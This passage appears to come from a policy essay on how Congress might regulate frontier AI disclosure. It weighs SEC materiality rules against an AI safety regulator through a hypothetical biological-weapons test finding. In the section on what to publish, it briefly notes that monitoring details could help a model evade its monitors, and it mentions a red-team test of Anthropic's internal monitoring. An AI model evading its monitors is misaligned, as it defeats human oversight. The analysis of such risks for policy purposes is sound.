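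Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, proposed that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could resolve direct conflicts. This seems the most promising basis for a compromise, though it would satisfy the industry only if states judged the federal rules strong enough not to add to them.

### Congress after the November elections

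Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The FRONTIER Act was in committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December as part of a larger package (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill, it expires in January, and Trahan will have to reintroduce it or her revision.

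Committee politics may influence the choice of regulator. The Energy and Commerce Committee has the FRONTIER Act, while a plan that put the SEC in charge would normally involve the Financial Services Committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee as of October. Some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

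The Democrats will also need Republican votes, because they are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, so he may well reject a federal minimum that lets states demand more.

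## How far the precedents fit frontier AI

Whichever agency Congress chooses, its hardest cases will be findings that have not yet harmed anyone. Suppose a publicly traded developer has $40 billion in yearly revenue. On 1 March, its staff find that a model due for release in mid-April crosses the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons. Managers see a 30 per cent chance of a delay that would cost $4 billion. The expected loss is therefore $1.2 billion, or 3 per cent of a year's revenue.

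### Is the finding material?

Companies and auditors often treat an error of less than 5 per cent as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this rule of thumb only as a first step. Under the bulletin, a smaller error could be material if, for example, it concerned an important part of the business or affected the company's compliance with regulations. A frontier developer's next model would surely count as an important part of its business. But the bulletin deals with errors in financial statements, and its text in the Federal Register (1999) warns that it is not definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts.

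The percentage also depends on what the company compares the loss with. If the developer makes $8 billion a year in profit, an expected loss of $1.2 billion is 15 per cent of that profit. At a company with $400 billion in revenue, the same loss would be only 0.3 per cent of revenue.

Managers might argue that investors would overreact to a delay that will probably not happen. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about merger talks, quoting a lower court's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits". Managers might also say that one small test proves too little. The Court considered a version of that argument in 2011 in *Matrixx Initiatives Inc v Siracusano*, a case about a company whose cold remedy some users blamed for the loss of their sense of smell. In an SEC brief for the case, the government argued that safety information can matter to investors without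 statistically significant proof, because customers, regulators and people considering lawsuits may react to it anyway. The Court agreed that materiality does not require such proof.

Materiality is therefore arguable, although the public danger is plain. The 3 per cent figure does not measure that danger, since a chip shortage with the same chance of causing the same delay would produce the same number. Managers can reduce the figure by becoming more determined to release the model. If they cut the chance of a delay to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $200 million, or 0.5 per cent of revenue, while the public becomes more likely to face the danger in April. Managers would have to add the possible cost of lawsuits and government orders after a release, but those are much harder to estimate.

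### Who would have to tell investors?

Even if the finding is material, the company must disclose it only if it has a duty to speak. Langevoort (2025) traces this requirement to *Chiarella v. United States*, an insider trading case that the Supreme Court later quoted in a footnote to *Basic*. He regrets the footnote, which the Court did not need in order to decide *Basic*, and thinks the Court could have limited the *Chiarella* rule to insider trading. But the Court relied on the same footnote in *Macquarie* in 2024.

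The listed developer's duty would probably come from Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which requires companies to describe in their annual and quarterly reports known uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC has said that "reasonably likely" is a lower standard than "more likely than not", so a 30 per cent chance could qualify. The next quarterly report would be due around 10 May, ten weeks after the finding.

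An unlisted rival with the same test result would not have to file a quarterly report. If it was not selling shares and had not misled its investors, it might not have to tell them about the result. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as large. Of the 9,001 recorded incidents it collected in which AI systems caused harm, 6,771 involved systems that no SEC-registered company had provided or used. OpenAI had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

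Registered companies did not always disclose the relevant risks either. Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the best-covered risks, but a general warning was enough to count as disclosure. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The hypothetical developer could likewise warn that criminals might misuse its models without mentioning what its staff found on 1 March.

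These figures are approximate because AI models did most of the sorting, with people checking samples, and because the incident databases depend on news coverage. The databases also contain only events that caused harm, so a private test result would not appear in them.

### Four ways to handle the finding

The dates below assume that an AI safety regulator requires developers to report a crossed threshold within 72 hours. No American law yet requires this. In the third arrangement, the regulator's standard also requires a public summary within 30 days.

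| Arrangement | When officials learn | When investors and the public learn | Who can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulator alone | Around 10 May, from the company's filing | Around 10 May, if the company judges the finding material | SEC staff, who have no expertise in biology | Unlisted companies may report nothing |
| AI safety regulator alone, in confidence | 4 March | Possibly never | The AI regulator | Outsiders cannot tell whether it acted |
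| AI safety regulator sets the standard, and other agencies match it or publish reasons | 4 March | By 31 March, from a summary | The AI regulator checks the test, and SEC staff check the filing | An agency may refuse for a weak reason |
| Separate duties met through one portal | 4 March | Around 10 May, if the company judges the finding material | Each agency, within its own field | Gaps in each law remain |

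#### The securities regulator alone

SEC staff could ask the developer to explain its filing, and the agency's enforcement lawyers could demand documents. But nobody there could repeat a test on pathogens, so they could judge only whether the company had fairly described the effect on its business. A filing that satisfied them might say that safety testing could delay an important product, which would be of little use to a biosecurity official.

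The arrangement gives the company a strong reason to be accurate, since investors can sue over a misleading filing. It also informs every investor at once. However, if the company judged the finding immaterial and released the model on time, people outside the company might never hear of it.

#### An AI safety regulator alone, in confidence

A confidential report would reach officials nearly ten weeks sooner, and the unlisted rival would have to send one too. Someone would then have to act on the reports, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass each one to a group of specialists. The group for biology and chemistry would already have a plan for the first steps, such as restricting access to the model. Because the clearinghouse would receive reports from every developer, it could also notice if two of them crossed the same threshold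 in the same month.

No American agency can do this yet. Mehta suggests CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, for the role, but notes that neither can compel developers to report incidents or punish them for failing to.

If the regulator received the report and did nothing, no shareholder or journalist would know to ask why. Silicon Valley Bank's investors similarly did not know that its examiners had 31 open findings.

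Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could partly remedy this by fining companies for harms that would otherwise cost them nothing. The EU can fine frontier developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For the hypothetical developer, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, equal to the expected loss from the delay. A possible fine of that size could make a finding material to investors even if the report to the regulator stayed secret.

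#### A common standard, with a duty to match it or explain

Here the AI regulator would define the threshold and decide what the public summary must contain. The SEC would then have a fixed time, perhaps 60 days as under section 12(i), to require a matching disclosure to investors or publish its reasons for refusing. If the SEC required the disclosure, a listed developer would have to report crossing the threshold whether or not it was material, as mine owners must report serious citations, so the argument over 3 per cent would no longer matter. The unlisted rival would publish the same kind of summary under the AI regulator's own rule.

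Each agency could check something the other could not. The AI regulator could compare a company's summary with the full test results. SEC staff could ask why the company's filing called a delay unlikely when the summary described a serious failure.

The SEC might refuse to match the standard on the ground that its disclosures serve a different purpose, the reason it gave for keeping its cyber rule separate. If neither Congress nor a court challenged that reason, the SEC would face few consequences. Investors could still read the public summary, but they would lose the protection of the liability that comes with an SEC filing.

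Another problem is that the hypothetical company set the threshold it crossed. If crossing a threshold automatically led to publication, developers would have a reason to set their thresholds higher or test less thoroughly. The regulator would therefore have to set the threshold and specify how thoroughly developers must test, just as federal inspectors, not mine owners, decide whether a violation is serious.

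Congress could also make the AI regulator explain its inaction. Mehta proposes an index of how quickly the industry's most powerful models are advancing, based on one that bank supervisors use for credit. The regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could still decide not to tighten its rules.

#### Separate duties through one portal

A single portal, like the one the European Commission proposed for cyber incidents, would reduce the developer's work but would not create any new duty. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a bad test result is not an incident, so the developer might have nothing to enter on 4 March unless Congress added a duty to report such results.

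A portal would be more useful if it let agencies compare reports. If SEC staff could see that a developer had reported a weapon finding to the safety regulator, they could ask why the developer's quarterly report left it out. Developers might then be more guarded in their reports to the safety regulator. The portal would also hold hazardous details from every developer in one place, which would make it an obvious target for hackers.

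### What could be public and what should stay confidential

The common standard works only if a public summary can inform investors without helping an attacker. The most detailed attempt to set out what frontier developers can safely publish is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). It covers models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also use them. It divides information roughly as follows.

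| Subject | Could be public | Should stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on standard tests; broad differences from released models | Detailed figures on computing power; product plans |
| Usage | General kinds of task | Where models work in the training process, and with how much autonomy |
| Safety measures | Methods of training models to behave well; a general description of safeguards | Details of monitoring systems and any weaknesses found in them |
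| Governance | Forbidden uses; how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure would help outsiders judge how much damage an internal accident could do and help developers find their own mistakes. In one of their examples, a researcher from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

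Publishing such details could also help an attacker, or a model trying to evade its monitors. Competitors might learn a developer's research strategy, and if they saw it moving computing power to internal research, they might speed up their own internal research. For these reasons, Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and send the details to regulators and trusted evaluators, every 90 days or sooner if a developer's internal use changed significantly.

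The same division would work for a weapon finding, although their paper is not mainly about weapons. One of the four disclosures they consider most important is how the abilities of internal and public models differ. The hypothetical developer could say publicly that an unreleased model had crossed its biological weapons threshold, that the release date was under review, and what kind of safeguards it was adding. It would tell only officials which pathogen the test involved, which step the model helped with and which prompts produced the answer. Investors could estimate the cost of a delay without those details.

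The timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company promised to publish summaries of its capability reports, without sensitive details, "when we deploy a model". Under a promise like that, a developer that postponed deploying a dangerous model would also postpone publishing the summary of what it had found.

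Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic when a delay could cost a company $4 billion. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. This is a serious problem, because a company that does not look for a dangerous capability has nothing to report.

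Giving outside testers access would help with both problems, and it is at least practical. Charnock and colleagues note that METR examined the strongest internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for a risk report in 2026.

### Where the bank analogy breaks down

In banking, the SEC set the disclosure standard and the bank supervisors followed it. The common standard described above would reverse those roles, with the SEC following a new AI regulator. By 1974 the SEC had four decades of disclosure rules, which the bank agencies could eventually adopt by cross-reference. The AI regulator would have few rules for the SEC to adopt and would probably revise them often.

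The bank agencies were also following rules written for investors to inform investors, whereas the SEC would be following rules written for public safety and could conclude in good faith that investors didn't need some of them. Section 12(i) lets an agency depart from a rule on such grounds. If Congress copied that exception, the SEC could use it to avoid most of the standard. Congress would do better to require the disclosure directly, as it did for mines.

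#### No established examiner

Federal examiners have inspected national banks since the 1860s. AI has no equivalent examiners, and Mehta notes that CAISI has shifted its focus towards standards and innovation since 2025. AI examiners would also need a way to compare companies. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with its risky assets because both are measured in dollars, but there is no accepted unit for how dangerous a model is.

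Mehta proposes a measure that multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many users and systems it can reach. A model that scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach would count for 5 per cent of its computing power. The hypothetical model has almost no reach before its release, so it would get a low score just when its developer discovered that it could help build a weapon. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for highly capable models and allows controls to tighten as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold. These corrections are sensible, but the measure is still untested.

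Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government regulator could keep up with the technology. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to oversee developers that opt in, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He also proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost every week. This would prevent the hypothetical developer from adjusting the model on 2 March and then claiming that the finding concerned a version that no longer existed.

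But a developer could avoid this oversight by not joining. The protection from lawsuits could also make findings less material, because shareholders would lose less from misuse if victims could not sue. Ball's scheme could leave investors with less information than they get now unless the private bodies had to publish their findings.

#### State agencies

A duty on federal agencies to match a standard or explain would not bind California's Office of Emergency Services. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, though it can displace state laws that conflict with federal ones. If Congress left the state laws in place, California could keep its own deadlines and forms without giving a reason. This problem did not arise under section 12(i) because federal agencies already supervised every insured bank, including those with state charters.

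#### Classified findings

Bank examination findings are confidential but rarely classified. A finding about biological weapons might become classified if government scientists helped with the test. The SEC staff who review the developer's filings and some of its directors and lawyers might then lack the clearance to read the finding. An SEC rule bars companies from including classified information in those filings, so investors might learn that the model's release was delayed but not why.

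Secrecy would also weaken the duty to explain. If an agency departed from the common standard because of classified facts, it could not publish its detailed reasons. It could give them to congressional committees with the right clearances, but investors and most researchers could not judge them.

#### Foreign regulators

Other countries' regulators would not have to follow an American standard either. If US officials classified part of a safety finding, the developer might be unable to include that part in the report that the EU's Code of Practice requires when a model goes on sale. The developer would then have to keep the model off the European market or persuade the EU's AI Office to accept a less complete report.

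Mehta cites the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, as a model for coordinating countries without a global regulator. The committee writes common standards, and each country's supervisor applies them at home. He suggests a shared form for AI reports, with bodies such as the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute handling the reports in their own jurisdictions. A shared form would be useful, but bank supervisors can enforce the Basel standards on their own banks. AI safety institutes can test models but cannot fine the companies that make them, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so for now a developer could ignore the form in some countries without penalty.
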